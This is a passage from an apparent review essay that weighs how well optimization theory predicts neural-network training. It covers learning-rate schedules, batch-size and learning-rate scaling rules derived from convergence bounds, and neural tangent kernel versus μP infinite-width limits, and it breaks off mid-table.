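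The sudden drop during the cooldown is the most striking match. With WSD at its best base rate and T = 50,000, the bound falls from about 4.35 to 2.16 units of DG/√T over the cooldown. The distance term falls only from 1.21 to 1.08, while the rest, which comes from the size of the recent steps, falls from 3.13 to 1.08. So in the convex model, the cooldown removes the disturbance that large steps cause and reveals the slow progress made during the stable phase.

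All of this is accommodation in the sense that the results came before the theory. But nobody tuned a parameter to get the factor of two, so the explanation is more like general relativity's account of Mercury's orbit than a curve fitted to two losses. The remaining worry is that the theorists could choose which bound to compare.

### New tests on small language models

Schaipp and colleagues also derived two recipes and tested them. The first is for switching to linear decay after tuning the base rate for WSD with a 20% cooldown. According to the bound, the new base rate should be e^0.7 times the old one, or about twice as large.

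In one experiment, a 124-million-parameter model was trained for 50,000 steps at each combination of four base learning rates and seven cooldown fractions. For each fraction, a curve of the form A/γ + Bγ + C, where γ is the base learning rate, was fitted to the final losses, and its lowest point was taken as the best rate. The ratios between these best rates followed the curve predicted by the bound almost exactly. Linear decay reached a loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% cooldown.

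This is fairly strong evidence, but the form of the fitted curve comes from the bound, and a poor fit would be hard to notice with three parameters fitted to four runs. Still, the procedure doesn't force the seven lowest points to line up as predicted.

The second recipe is for extending a WSD run. The best base rate falls as 1/√T, where T is the run length, so a run of twice the length should have used about 0.71 times the original rate from the beginning. Because the early steps have already used the higher rate, the later ones have to compensate with a rate that is lower still. In the simulations, the best rate for the added steps was 0.525 times the original for a doubled run and 0.375 times for a fourfold one.

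The experiments extended 50,000-step runs of 124-million- and 210-million-parameter models to 100,000 and 200,000 steps. Lowering the learning rate as predicted improved the final loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the rate unchanged. Matching that improvement at the unchanged rate would have required about 6% more training in the shorter extension and 7.25% more in the longer one. The loss also dropped suddenly when the rate was lowered, as it does in the bound, but then fell more slowly than expected.

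The improvement is useful, but it's weak evidence for the number 0.525. The experiment compared that reduction with no reduction, so a reduction to 0.71 or 0.4 might have worked just as well. A 60% cooldown that started right after step 40,000 did even better than the 20% cooldown with the lowered rate. That option also came from the bound, as another way to double the run's length.

The bound also seems to overestimate the gains. In the table, switching from WSD to linear decay lowers the bound by 7.4%. The Chinchilla scaling law, a standard formula for how loss falls with data and model size, gives an excess loss of roughly 0.6 nats for a model of this size after 50,000 steps, while the fits by Bu and colleagues to the same Chinchilla runs give a figure nearer 0.4. If the real excess loss also fell by 7.4%, the gain would be between 0.03 and 0.04 nats, about three times the 0.0125 that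 Schaipp and colleagues observed. A similar calculation for the doubled run gives 0.03 to 0.05, compared with about 0.01 in the experiment. These estimates are rough, because the Chinchilla runs used different data and a different tokenizer, but they suggest that the bound is better at finding the best learning rate than at predicting how much a worse one raises the loss.

Most of these experiments used AdamW, but the bound is for SGD. Schaipp and colleagues therefore also trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, using SGD with momentum, which is closer to the theorem's conditions. The best learning rate for cosine was again about twice the best rate for WSD, and linear decay with the transferred rate beat WSD.

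### Did the theorists choose the bound that fits?

In the last column of the table, the standard bound on the average loss is numerically smaller for every schedule, yet it ranks the constant schedule first and cosine last. Two valid theorems about the same algorithm therefore lead to opposite advice about which schedule to use. When Schaipp and colleagues repeated their simulations with a bound of this type, the curves no longer resembled real training.

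However, theorists had a reason to prefer the last-iterate bound before anyone compared the curves. Defazio and colleagues argued in 2023 that theorists should analyze the final weights because those are the ones people use. The older bound describes averaged weights and may be a reasonable guide to those. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites findings by other researchers that a constant learning rate can beat cosine with appropriate weight averaging.

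The assumption about gradients is harder to defend in this way. Schaipp and colleagues tried three versions, in which the typical gradient norm stays constant, falls as 1/√t or falls as 1/t. The sudden drop is clearly visible only when the norm stays constant. If they had assumed shrinking gradients, they would have predicted a smoother curve and a clear advantage for WSD over cosine. They suggest that kinks in the loss or noise from mini-batches might keep gradient norms from vanishing in practice, but leave the explanation to future work.

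Unlike D, gradient norms are easy to measure during a run. Defazio and colleagues used these measurements to design a new schedule for the next run. Their method lowers the learning rate where gradients are large and produces a warmup phase, which engineers had previously added by hand. The new schedules matched or beat the standard ones on most of eight convex classification problems. On the Sensorless problem, training error fell from 11.29% with linear decay to 10.71%. Defazio and colleagues also report gains on neural networks. Replacing an assumed constant with measured values therefore improved the results, as Laymon's test requires. The method still involves some judgment, because the researchers chose by eye how much to smooth the measurements.

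The drop also occurs in the loss of convex problems, so neither a loose proof nor a neural network is needed to produce it. Schaipp and colleagues tested whether the proof was responsible by computing a lower bound. For runs of 60 steps, they used an optimization program to search for the convex function on which gradient descent does worst at a given step. The resulting worst-case losses have the same shape as the upper bound, including the drop. The drop also appears in the actual loss of a convex problem with only two weights, where the aim is to minimize the largest of 20 errors. It is still unexplained why convex theory should fit networks whose loss is not convex.

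### Longer runs and larger models

Bu and colleagues turned the bound into a forecasting formula by giving up the original meanings of D, G and the minimum loss and fitting all three to data. This also let them apply the formula to AdamW and Muon. In one test, they fitted it to the first half of a run and predicted the second half, for ResNet-18 on images and for the 124-million-parameter language model GPT-2. The forecasts had an R² of at least 0.95, including under a cyclic schedule, in which the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls.

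They then trained GPT-2 models for between 100 and 500,000 steps, scaling the peak learning rate as 1/√T. For runs longer than about 2,500 steps, the final loss was close to linear in 1/√T, and this line extrapolated to runs about 80 times longer. They also report extrapolation across a 70-fold range of model sizes, from 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. But their formula has a separate floor and slope for each model size, so only the learning rate carries over directly from the small model to the large one. They also found that the formula fails to predict test loss when a model severely overfits its training data.

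The fits do not settle the exponent. Bu and colleagues fitted the 1/√T law to the Chinchilla runs separately for each model size and obtained R² scores of at least 0.978. But a single formula fitted to all those runs, with a floor that depends on model size, gives an exponent of about 0.37 rather than 0.5. Both exponents can fit the data because the floor is unknown.

*Universal scaling law* extends the approach to Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active for each token. The paper fits its curve to Microsoft's smaller models and to three checkpoints from the first 23% of the large model's training. The curve predicted the final loss to within 0.3% across a 130-fold increase in compute. That is an error of about 0.0024 on a loss of 0.80, or roughly 2% of the part of the loss above the fitted floor.

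Convex theory deserves only part of the credit for this impressive forecast. The level of the final loss comes from a power law that Microsoft had already fitted and published, while the shape of the curve comes from the convex bound, with fitted coefficients. Microsoft had also released the results before the forecast was made, so the later checkpoints were held out but already public. Microsoft's peak learning rate fell as T^−0.573, close to the predicted 1/√T. But in another collection of models, the rate fell as 1/T and the rescaled loss curves still overlapped, so the overlap is not evidence for the 1/√T rule in particular.

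### Two rival accounts of the cooldown

Wen and colleagues explain WSD with a picture of the loss as a deep valley with a river at the bottom. Training makes lasting progress by moving downstream, where the slope is gentle, while noise makes the weights bounce between the steep hillsides. In their model the expected loss is approximately

loss on the river after traveling Σγηₖ + (d − 1)γηₜσ²/2

where the sum runs over all steps k up to the current step t, γηₜ is the current learning rate, d is the number of weights and σ² is the noise variance in each steep direction. A large learning rate gives faster progress along the river but keeps the weights higher up the hillsides. The cooldown brings them down.

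Wen and colleagues tested the river-valley picture by measuring the loss along straight lines between checkpoints of a 124-million-parameter model. Between two checkpoints from the stable phase, the loss fell and then rose, as it would along a line across a valley. Between the start and end of a cooldown, it fell steadily. Both results fit the picture, but a convex loss could also produce them, and the simplest river valley they describe is itself convex.

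They also suggest that the valley arises because predictable tokens form the river and uncertain ones form the hillsides. The convex bound doesn't address the valley's cause. In a toy language where a model predicts a person's name from their city, the total curvature for each city is 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of residents with name i. This is 0 if all residents have the same name and 0.9 if ten names are equally common. The stable phase mainly taught the model the predictable names, and the cooldown improved its predictions of the uncertain ones.

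Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, started from data instead. They noticed that runs with the same total of learning rates end at similar losses, and then worked out a correction for decay. If S is the sum of the learning rates so far, their formula is

loss = L₀ + A·S^−α − (reductions due to decay)

Each cut in the learning rate lowers the later loss by an amount proportional to the size of the cut. This reduction grows gradually and then levels off, following another power law. The formula has seven fitted parameters, while the convex bound needs only a floor, D and G to give a complete curve.

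The formula predicted new results despite its extra parameters. After fitting it to a constant, a cosine and a two-stage schedule, Luo and colleagues predicted the loss under a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule and in runs three times longer. R² was above 0.997 for models with 25 to 400 million parameters. They also searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss. The schedule they found looked like WSD and beat both WSD and cosine in a real run.

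Luo and colleagues' result may be consistent with the convex bound, even though the bound favors linear decay over the whole run. They held the peak learning rate fixed, and at a fixed peak rate the bound can also favor a shorter cooldown. A fair comparison would tune the peak rate separately for each schedule.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

The factor of two between schedules is weaker evidence for the convex bound than it first appears, because a simpler rule predicts nearly the same factor. Both rival accounts would suggest keeping the total of the learning rates equal across schedules. That total is 0.9γT for WSD with a 20% cooldown and 0.5γT for linear decay or cosine, so switching from WSD to either one would mean multiplying the base rate by 1.8. The long-run formula from the bound gives 1.94 for linear decay, and experiments with only four base rates can hardly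 distinguish the two values. With a 1% cooldown, however, the bound gives 2.7 and the equal-total rule gives 2.0, so a finely spaced sweep of learning rates could distinguish them.

A second experiment would train at the constant rate that is best for T steps, but continue to 40T and branch off a 20% cooldown at several points. According to the bound, the excess loss after cooldown levels off at half its value at T, because the rate is too high for further progress. Between 10T and 40T, it should fall by less than 4% of its value at T. If it follows a power law with an exponent between 0.37 and 0.5, it should fall by 16 or 17% of that value over the same range. With a small model and a T of 5,000 steps, the experiment would take only 200,000 steps plus the cooldowns.

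Researchers could separate the river-valley picture from the convex bound by changing the batch size, which changes the noise. The height above the river is proportional to the noise variance in the river-valley formula, so a batch four times as large should make the drop about a quarter as big, provided the learning rate stays the same and the stable phase lasts long enough for the weights to settle. The drop in the convex bound depends on G², which includes the squared size of the true gradient as well as the noise, and the two-weight example had a drop with no noise. If the drop stopped shrinking at very large batch sizes, the noise term alone could not explain it. Researchers would have to measure both parts of G², because the two predictions agree wherever noise makes up nearly all of it.

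## Do batch-size and learning-rate rules derived from bounds hold in practice?

A learning-rate schedule applies within a single run, but engineers also have to change settings between runs. They usually tune on short runs and then train for much longer, or on more machines with larger batches. A scaling rule is a formula for making these changes, such as doubling the learning rate when the batch size quadruples. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues, 2026) derives several such rules by finding the settings that minimize a convergence bound, which it uses as a stand-in for performance.

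### Minimizing Kovalev's bound

They started from a bound by Kovalev (2025), in *Understanding Gradient Orthogonalization for Deep Learning via Non-Euclidean Trust-Region Optimization*. The bound doesn't require convexity, and it covers optimizers whose steps have a fixed length, however large the gradient is. One is Muon, which evens out the gradient of each weight matrix so that no direction dominates the step. Another is sign descent with momentum, a common simplified model of Adam, which moves every weight by the same amount in a direction set by the sign of its averaged gradient.

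Without noise or momentum, a step of length γ lowers the loss by at least γ times the gradient norm, minus Lγ²/2 for curvature, where L is the smoothness constant. K steps can't lower the loss by more than Δ, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. So at least one of the K gradients has a norm of at most Δ/(γK) + Lγ/2.

Momentum and mini-batch noise add further terms. From here on, T is the number of training tokens rather than steps, and b is the number of tokens in a batch, so K = T/b. In the form that Shulgin and colleagues use, the bound is

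smallest expected gradient norm ≤ Δ/(γK) + 2ρσ/(α√b·K) + 2ρσ√(α/b) + 7Lγ/2 + 2Lγ/α

Here σ measures the gradient noise, α is the weight of the newest gradient in the momentum average (0.1 for a momentum of 0.9), and ρ converts between two ways of measuring a gradient's length. Nobody knows Δ, σ or L before a run.

The last-iterate bound behind the schedule predictions limits the final loss, while Kovalev's bound limits only the gradient at the best step of the run. A small gradient doesn't guarantee a low loss when the function isn't convex, so Kovalev's bound is harder to justify as a proxy for performance.

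With fixed momentum and a long run, the second term becomes negligible. Replacing K with T/b and collecting the constants leaves

score = C₁b/(γT) + C₂/√b + C₃γ

Only the first and last terms contain γ. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives γ = √(C₁b/(C₃T)), so the best learning rate scales as b^½T^−½. With this learning rate, the score becomes 2√(C₁C₃b/T) + C₂/√b. The first term grows with batch size because larger batches leave fewer steps, while the second shrinks because larger batches are less noisy. The score is smallest at b = C₂√T/(2√(C₁C₃)), so the best batch size scales as T^½ and the corresponding learning rate as T^−¼.

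Shulgin and colleagues set all the constants to 1 in their numerical checks because the constants don't affect these exponents, though they do affect where the power law begins. With a momentum of 0.999 and constants of 1, the best batch size stays at its minimum until about a billion tokens, then starts to grow. An engineer can't tell from the theory whether a planned run is long enough for the rule to apply.

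Suppose a team has found the best learning rate and batch size for one budget and now has 16 times as many tokens. At the old optimum, noise accounts for half of the score and the other two terms for a quarter each, whatever the constants are. That is enough to compare the options:

| What the team changes | Batch size | Learning rate | Steps | Score (was 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | same | same | 16 times as many | 0.77 |
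| Learning rate only | same | one quarter | 16 times as many | 0.63 |
| Both | 4 times | one half | 4 times as many | 0.50 |

The rule changes if the team also tunes momentum. Minimizing the bound over all three settings gives a batch size that scales as T^(1/6), or 1.6 times as large in this example. Any batch-size growth up to T^½ gives the same rate of improvement, provided the team retunes momentum and the learning rate to match. The same method gives no best batch size for plain SGD under the standard non-convex bound, because b cancels once the learning rate is tuned. The prediction of one half therefore depends on the optimizer and on holding momentum fixed.

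### Comparing the exponents with published fits

Shulgin and colleagues compare their result with four empirical studies, by DeepSeek, the StepLaw team, von Rütte and colleagues, and Filatov and colleagues. They describe the batch-size exponents, which range from 0.327 to 0.823, as reasonably consistent with the predicted 0.5. For 100 times more tokens, the batch would grow 4.5 times with the smallest exponent and 44 times with the largest, compared with a predicted 10.

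The lowest figure, DeepSeek's 0.327, is also mislabeled. It is an exponent in compute, not tokens, as the formulas reproduced in *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) confirm. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) converts it to a token exponent of 0.688. The same conversion changes DeepSeek's learning-rate exponent from −0.125 to about −0.26.

| Source | Batch-size exponent | Batch growth for 100 times more tokens | Learning-rate exponent |
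|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, fixed momentum | 0.5 | 10 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek, converted to tokens | 0.688 | 24 | −0.26 |
| StepLaw | 0.571 | 14 | +0.31 |
| von Rütte and colleagues | 0.823 | 44 | +0.28 |
| Filatov and colleagues | 0.45 ± 0.07 | 8 | −0.28 ± 0.07 |

The batch-size column is weak evidence for the theory. Someone with no theory might split the extra tokens evenly between larger batches and more steps, which gives the same exponent of one half. Values as different as 0.45 and 0.82 would also have seemed reasonably consistent with many other predictions.

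Fitted exponents are unstable, so the column is not strong evidence against the theory either. When Schaipp refitted the StepLaw runs, the exponent was 0.584 with all the data and 0.468 without the runs that had the largest token budgets. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model trained with Muon, also finds that its fitted law depends strongly on the formula and on the dataset used to measure the loss.

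Schaipp made better use of the bound by keeping its form and fitting its exponents:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/b^p + C/K^q

where N is the number of parameters. For a fixed token budget, the best batch size then scales with an exponent of q/(p + q), which is one half whenever p and q are equal. The fit gave 0.566. With only two randomly chosen batch sizes for each combination of model size and token budget, it still gave 0.555, while a power law fitted directly to the best batch sizes collapsed to 0.210. So the separate terms for batch size and steps appear to capture something real about training. The fit isn't right in every respect, though, since on this dataset it put the lowest attainable loss near zero, which is impossible for real text.

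The learning-rate column is a more serious problem. For 100 times more tokens, the learning rate falls to about a third under the theory but quadruples under StepLaw. Shulgin and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that the learning rate could rise if the batch grows quickly and momentum is retuned too, in which case its exponent would be the batch-size exponent minus ¾. This defense yields new predictions, as Lakatos required, but the predicted exponents are −0.18 for StepLaw and +0.07 for von Rütte and colleagues, while the measured values are +0.31 and +0.28. DeepSeek's apparent agreement with the theory is weak support, because its models grew along with its token budgets, and larger models tend to need lower learning rates.

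The theory does better when the batch size stays fixed. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) finds that the best learning rate then falls as the token budget grows, as predicted. But the fitted exponent is about −0.25, not the predicted −0.5, so training on 16 times as many tokens would halve the best learning rate rather than quarter it.

Shulgin and colleagues also ran their own experiment, training a 160-million-parameter transformer on up to 5 billion tokens with Adam and a constant learning rate after warmup. At a batch size of 32 sequences, the best learning rate fell from 0.003 to 0.001 after 2.5 billion tokens. At the end of training, it was 0.001 for a batch of 32, 0.003 for 128 and 0.01 for 512. Both trends go in the predicted direction. However, the best rate rose tenfold for a 16-fold larger batch, while the square-root rule predicts a fourfold rise. If the tested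 rates were about a factor of three apart, as these values suggest, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 30, a range that includes both the fourfold rise and the 16-fold rise that a linear rule predicts. The support is therefore qualitative, as Shulgin and colleagues say.

### A bound on the loss with a different exponent

Islamov, Machacek and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Batch Size in Stochastic Conditional Gradient Methods*, studied a similar family of optimizers but added the assumption that the gradient norm is always at least μ times the excess loss, for some constant μ. Under this assumption, a small gradient guarantees a low loss.

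Up to constants and logarithms, Islamov and colleagues' bound on the excess loss is the largest of three terms. The first shrinks as the batch size b grows. The second depends only on the token budget T and falls as T^−⅓. The third grows in proportion to b/T because large batches leave too few steps. The second term is the largest over a middle range of batch sizes, so batch size doesn't affect the bound there. Islamov and colleagues choose the top of this range because large batches use hardware more efficiently. The batch size then scales as T^⅔ and the step size as T^−⅓, while momentum stays fixed. With 16 times as many tokens, the batch would be 6.3 times as large and the step size would fall to 0.4 of its old value.

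The exponent of ⅔ therefore describes the largest batch that does not worsen the bound, which is not quite the same as the best batch. It also falls within the range of published fits, so we can't use them to choose between bounds.

Islamov and colleagues did more than most theorists to check their assumptions. In a 124-million-parameter model, the gradient norm was roughly linear in the loss once the loss fell below 5. Gradient variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to batch size, with a fitted exponent of 0.9. They also estimated L, μ and ρ during training and used them to adjust the rule for model size.

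They tuned the small model on 1.3 billion tokens and predicted the settings for a model with 1 billion parameters and 10.8 billion tokens. The predicted step size and momentum were close to the best ones tested. A batch of 1,024 sequences, near the predicted 1,120, gave a loss 0.005 to 0.01 nats lower than 2,048 and 0.03 to 0.04 nats lower than 4,096. The method succeeded here, but the result doesn't specifically support the exponent of ⅔. Ignoring the small adjustment for model size, ⅔ gives a batch of about 1,050 and ½ gives about 740, and the tested batch sizes were too far apart to distinguish the two.

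Another of their results conflicts with the theory. At a fixed token budget, the step size in their theorem is inversely proportional to the number of steps, so it should grow in proportion to the batch size. But among the values they tested, the same step size was best for batches of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 sequences. This doesn't clearly refute the theorem, because it also calls for less momentum at larger batches and they held momentum fixed.

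### Rules that preserve the training dynamics

Researchers can also start from a training run that already works and choose settings that keep its course the same when the batch size changes. They usually do this with a stochastic differential equation, which describes a continuous path driven by drift and random noise.

Each SGD step moves the weights by the learning rate γ times the gradient. With a batch size of b tokens, there are 1/b steps per token, so the drift per token is proportional to γ/b. The noise variance is proportional to γ²/b per step, and therefore to γ²/b² per token. Drift and variance per token both stay the same if γ/b does, so a batch 16 times as large needs a learning rate 16 times as large. Engineers call this the linear scaling rule.

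For Adam, earlier work with these equations gave the same square-root rule for the learning rate as the bounds. The two approaches disagree about Muon. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) derives a rule from each. Its differential equation makes the learning rate proportional to the batch size and raises the momentum coefficient to the power of the ratio of the new batch size to the old. Its bound, which differs from Kovalev's but has the same trade-off between step length and number of steps, gives the square-root rule with unchanged momentum. For a batch 16 times as large, the differential equation multiplies the learning rate by 16 and lowers a momentum of 0.95 to 0.44, while the bound multiplies the learning rate by 4 and keeps momentum at 0.95. Neither rule changes weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

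Neither derivation contains a mathematical error. They have different aims, since one is meant to reproduce a run that worked well at a small batch size and the other to find the best settings for a large one. Still, the two rules could hardly differ by a factor of four if both worked as claimed.

### Testing hundreds of rules

Dang and colleagues then tested both rules against a large set of alternatives. They used Muon for the weight matrices and AdamW for the remaining parameters, tuned the settings at one batch size, and used each rule to set them at other batch sizes. Each learning rate and weight decay could stay fixed, grow with the square root of the batch size, or grow linearly. Each momentum-type coefficient could stay fixed or change so that its memory spans the same number of tokens. This gave 216 rules for a language model trained on 1.7 billion tokens and 648 for an image classifier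 trained on CIFAR-5M, a dataset large enough to train on without repeating examples. They scored each rule by the gap between its loss and the best rule's loss at each batch size. For comparison, they also retuned all the settings at each batch size.

In language modeling, they started from batches of 128,000 tokens. At batches of 1 million tokens or more, both theoretical rules did worse than leaving every setting unchanged. The best rule overall kept both learning rates fixed and increased the weight decay of the matrices linearly, which Bergsma and colleagues had already recommended for AdamW on largely empirical grounds. However, the best rules at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens used the square-root rule for learning rates.

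On CIFAR-5M, the bound-based rule came within 0.006 nats of full retuning and was the best of all 648 rules. A rule picked at random would be unlikely to finish first, so this counts in favor of the bound. But many rules perform almost equally well on this task. Those ranked 151st and 250th differ by only 0.0015 nats in average score. The rule that won in language modeling did no better here than leaving the settings unchanged.

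These tests were fairly severe because Dang and colleagues derived the rules from theory without fitting them to the results, and the alternatives tested included making no adjustment.

### Different exponents in different directions

To explain the results, Dang and colleagues studied a quadratic loss in which each direction has its own curvature and gradient noise. They used sign descent with momentum, which Muon reduces to when each matrix has a single entry.

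Suppose the noise in a single example is 100 times as large as the gradient in one direction. Ignoring momentum, a batch of 16 examples gets the sign right only 51.6% of the time, and a batch of 256 gets it right 56.4% of the time. Average progress per step depends on how far these figures exceed 50%, so it is about four times as large with the bigger batch. Since there are 16 times fewer steps, each has to be four times as long to cover the same distance, which is the square-root rule. In a direction where the gradient is as large as the noise, both batches get the sign right almost every time. The bigger batch then adds almost nothing to the progress per step, so each step has to be 16 times as long, which is the linear rule.

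The right exponent moves from one half toward one as the ratio of squared curvature to noise variance increases. A real network has some directions where this ratio is high and others where it is low, so a single learning rate can't suit them all.

Dang and colleagues looked for this effect in the language model. At various points in a run with 128,000-token batches, they switched to 2-million-token batches and multiplied the learning rate of the matrices by four, as the square-root rule requires. This raised the loss compared with continuing at the small batch size. They then repeated the switch but kept the small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest directions out of about 85 million. This removed 35 to 59.5% of the extra loss over the next 1,024 small-batch steps for switches between steps 1,000 and 9,000. Keeping the small-batch updates in 768 random directions instead changed the extra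 loss by at most 3%. The effect disappeared for switches near the end of training, after the learning rate had decayed.

This is stronger evidence about where the damage occurs than about its cause, because Dang and colleagues chose the directions by sharpness alone and did not measure the noise in them. The larger steps might simply have overshot in these sharp directions. If so, the steps there would need to be shorter, but the linear rule would make them four times longer still. Keeping the small-batch updates would help under either explanation. Researchers could test which explanation is right by using large batches everywhere and changing only the learning rate in the 768 directions.

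### Which assumption failed?

None of this refutes the theorems, but in language modeling it was wrong to assume that the learning rate with the lowest bound also gives the lowest loss.

Short runs are not a good excuse for the square-root rule at fixed momentum. Shulgin and colleagues dropped a term that matters most in short runs, and a 2-million-token batch leaves only about 800 steps. But that term doesn't contain the learning rate, so restoring it would not change the rule.

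A better explanation is that the constants no longer cancel. The bound describes all curvature with a single L and all noise with a single σ, and the derivation needs both to stay the same when the batch size changes. If different directions limit progress at different batch sizes, the effective constants change too. Dang and colleagues also suggest that the image classifier was much closer to convergence than the language model, which would explain why the bound worked only for the classifier. This is easy to test by training the language model for much longer at the same batch sizes. If the suggestion is right, the square-root rule should catch up with the other rules.

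These results are stronger evidence against one universal rule than against the use of bounds in general. Even within language modeling, the best rule changed between batches of 512,000 and 1 million tokens. The best optimizer also changed with batch size. After full retuning, SOAP was best at batches from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million it was third, 0.021 nats behind Shampoo, another optimizer. Still, the search covered only exponents of 0, ½ and 1, with one combination of optimizers and two tasks. An exponent of ¼ might have done better, and so might a rule that uses measured curvature and noise. Until someone finds a better rule, an engineer who wants to make language-model batches eight or more times larger should run a short sweep of learning rates at the new size instead of trusting either formula.

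## Why did one infinite-width theory carry over to real networks and another not?

Theorists can often remove unknown constants by studying an infinitely large network. A network's width, written n, is the number of neurons in each hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). As n grows, random differences between neurons average out, so theorists can calculate how the neurons behave collectively without tracking each one. Simon and colleagues compare this with the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but works well for real gases.

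A limit theorem guarantees that some quantity approaches a known value as the width n goes to infinity. The quantity could still be far from that value at a width of 4,096, the width of the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Suppose the error is at most C/√n. If C is 1, the error at this width is at most 0.016, but if C is 100, it could be as large as 1.6. C usually depends on the data and the length of training, so it is another uncontrolled constant. Some theorems don't give the rate. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) proves its main result only for "sufficiently large width".

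The infinite network may also lack a property that every finite network has, as with Norton's endless cylinder. Theorists have rigorous proofs for two infinite-width limits of neural networks, but only one of these limits keeps such a property.

### Two scalings of the same network

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, explain the difference using a network with one input, one output and one hidden layer. In a simplified version, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight u and then by a weight v, and the network adds up the results and multiplies the total by a scale factor. All weights start as random numbers of typical size 1.

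In the kernel scaling, the scale factor is 1/√n and the learning rate doesn't depend on n. In the mean-field scaling, the scale factor is 1/n and the learning rate is proportional to n. Suppose the input is 1, the base learning rate is 0.5, and the loss falls by one unit for each unit that the output rises. One gradient step then changes u by 0.5v/√n in the kernel scaling and by 0.5v in the mean-field scaling. The same formulas give the change in v, with u in place of v.

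| | Kernel, n = 100 | Kernel, n = 10,000 | Mean-field, n = 100 | Mean-field, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical output before the step | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Typical change in each weight | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change in the output | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |

The output rises by about 1 in every column because each of the n neurons adds about 1/n. In the kernel scaling, smaller movements of the neurons produce this rise as n grows, and in the limit the neurons don't move at all.

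The neural tangent kernel, named in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. For inputs x and x′ it is

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩

where f is the network's output and the gradients are with respect to the weights. In the example, K starts near 2 for an input of 1. The step changes it by roughly 0.02 at width 100 and 0.0002 at width 10,000. In the mean-field scaling, the same quantity (multiplied by n to allow for the larger learning rate) rises from 2 to about 2.5 at both widths.

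If the kernel K never changes, training is equivalent to linear regression on fixed features. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) summarizes the original theorem, in which the kernel converges to a fixed one as the width of every layer goes to infinity, for training up to any chosen time.

Several groups worked out the mean-field limit for networks with one hidden layer around 2018. Yang and Hu extended it to deeper networks with the maximal update parametrization, or μP, which makes the updates in every layer as large as possible without anything growing without bound as the width increases. They also proved that, within a broad family of scalings, an infinite network whose training is stable and changes its output either learns features, meaning that its hidden activations change by an amount that doesn't vanish, or follows a fixed kernel. The theorem covers only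 training times that don't grow with the width.

A finite network can show either behavior. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights grow and line up with those of the smaller network. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly move, although the loss still falls.

### The kernel theory's failed predictions

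The fixed kernel let theorists prove that very wide networks reach zero training loss and accurately predict the test error of linearized networks. But Yang and Hu show that an infinite network in the kernel limit gains nothing from pretraining on one task before learning another, even if training on the second task can change all of its weights. They tested this with Word2Vec, an early method for learning vectors that represent words. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, while networks that learned features separated the two groups. Large language models depend on pretraining, so the kernel limit fails to describe one of their most important properties.

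In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured the gap on an easier task, telling dogs from horses in small images. They compared a convolutional network with its infinite-width kernel and with the kernel computed from its initial weights. They used the kernel scaling throughout so that all three would agree at infinite width. For all three, the test error fell roughly as a power of the number of training images.

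| Model | Exponent | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Kernel from the initial weights | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed the width from 64 to 16 or 1,024, used a learning rate three times higher or ten times lower, trained on the full batch, or removed momentum. So the advantage doesn't come from one unusual setting, though they don't claim it appears on every dataset.

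Experiments supported the theorem itself. When Vyas and colleagues fixed the number of training images and kept widening the network, its performance improved at first, then got worse and moved toward that of the infinite kernel. They found the same pattern, with a stronger decline, on a second task with widths up to 4,096. Real networks in this scaling approach the kernel limit but perform best before reaching it. The equivalence requires a width much larger than the number of training examples, but in practice the width is nearly always much smaller.

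A theorist can make the kernel account more realistic by letting the kernel change and assuming that only some higher-order version of it stays fixed. By Laymon's test, this should bring the predictions closer to real networks. Vyas and colleagues found that these higher-order versions also changed substantially during training, and that the corrected models still didn't match the network's performance.

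The kernel theory may still be useful where features change little. Fine-tuning a language model starts from features learned in pretraining, and Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that it is close to linear in the weights.

### The best learning rate under μP

μP led to a prediction that engineers could use. At each width, one can plot the final loss against the learning rate. Under μP these curves should approach a fixed curve as the network gets wider, so the best learning rate should settle at a fixed value. An engineer could then find it on a narrow network and copy it to a wide one.

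The "fixed" rate is a base rate, which μP converts into a different rate for each type of layer. With Adam, μP divides the base rate by the width for the hidden weight matrices. The rate for the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, doesn't depend on the width. μP also starts the output layer with smaller weights and scales down the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others.

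*Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, tested this directly by training networks of different widths at many learning rates. For a simple image classifier under the standard scaling, the best rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under μP it stayed almost the same, and transformers gave a similar result. The team then copied settings from small models to much larger ones:

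| Large model | Small model | With copied settings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million parameters | 4 million | 35.33 BLEU (higher is better) | 35.00, tuned directly with the same compute |
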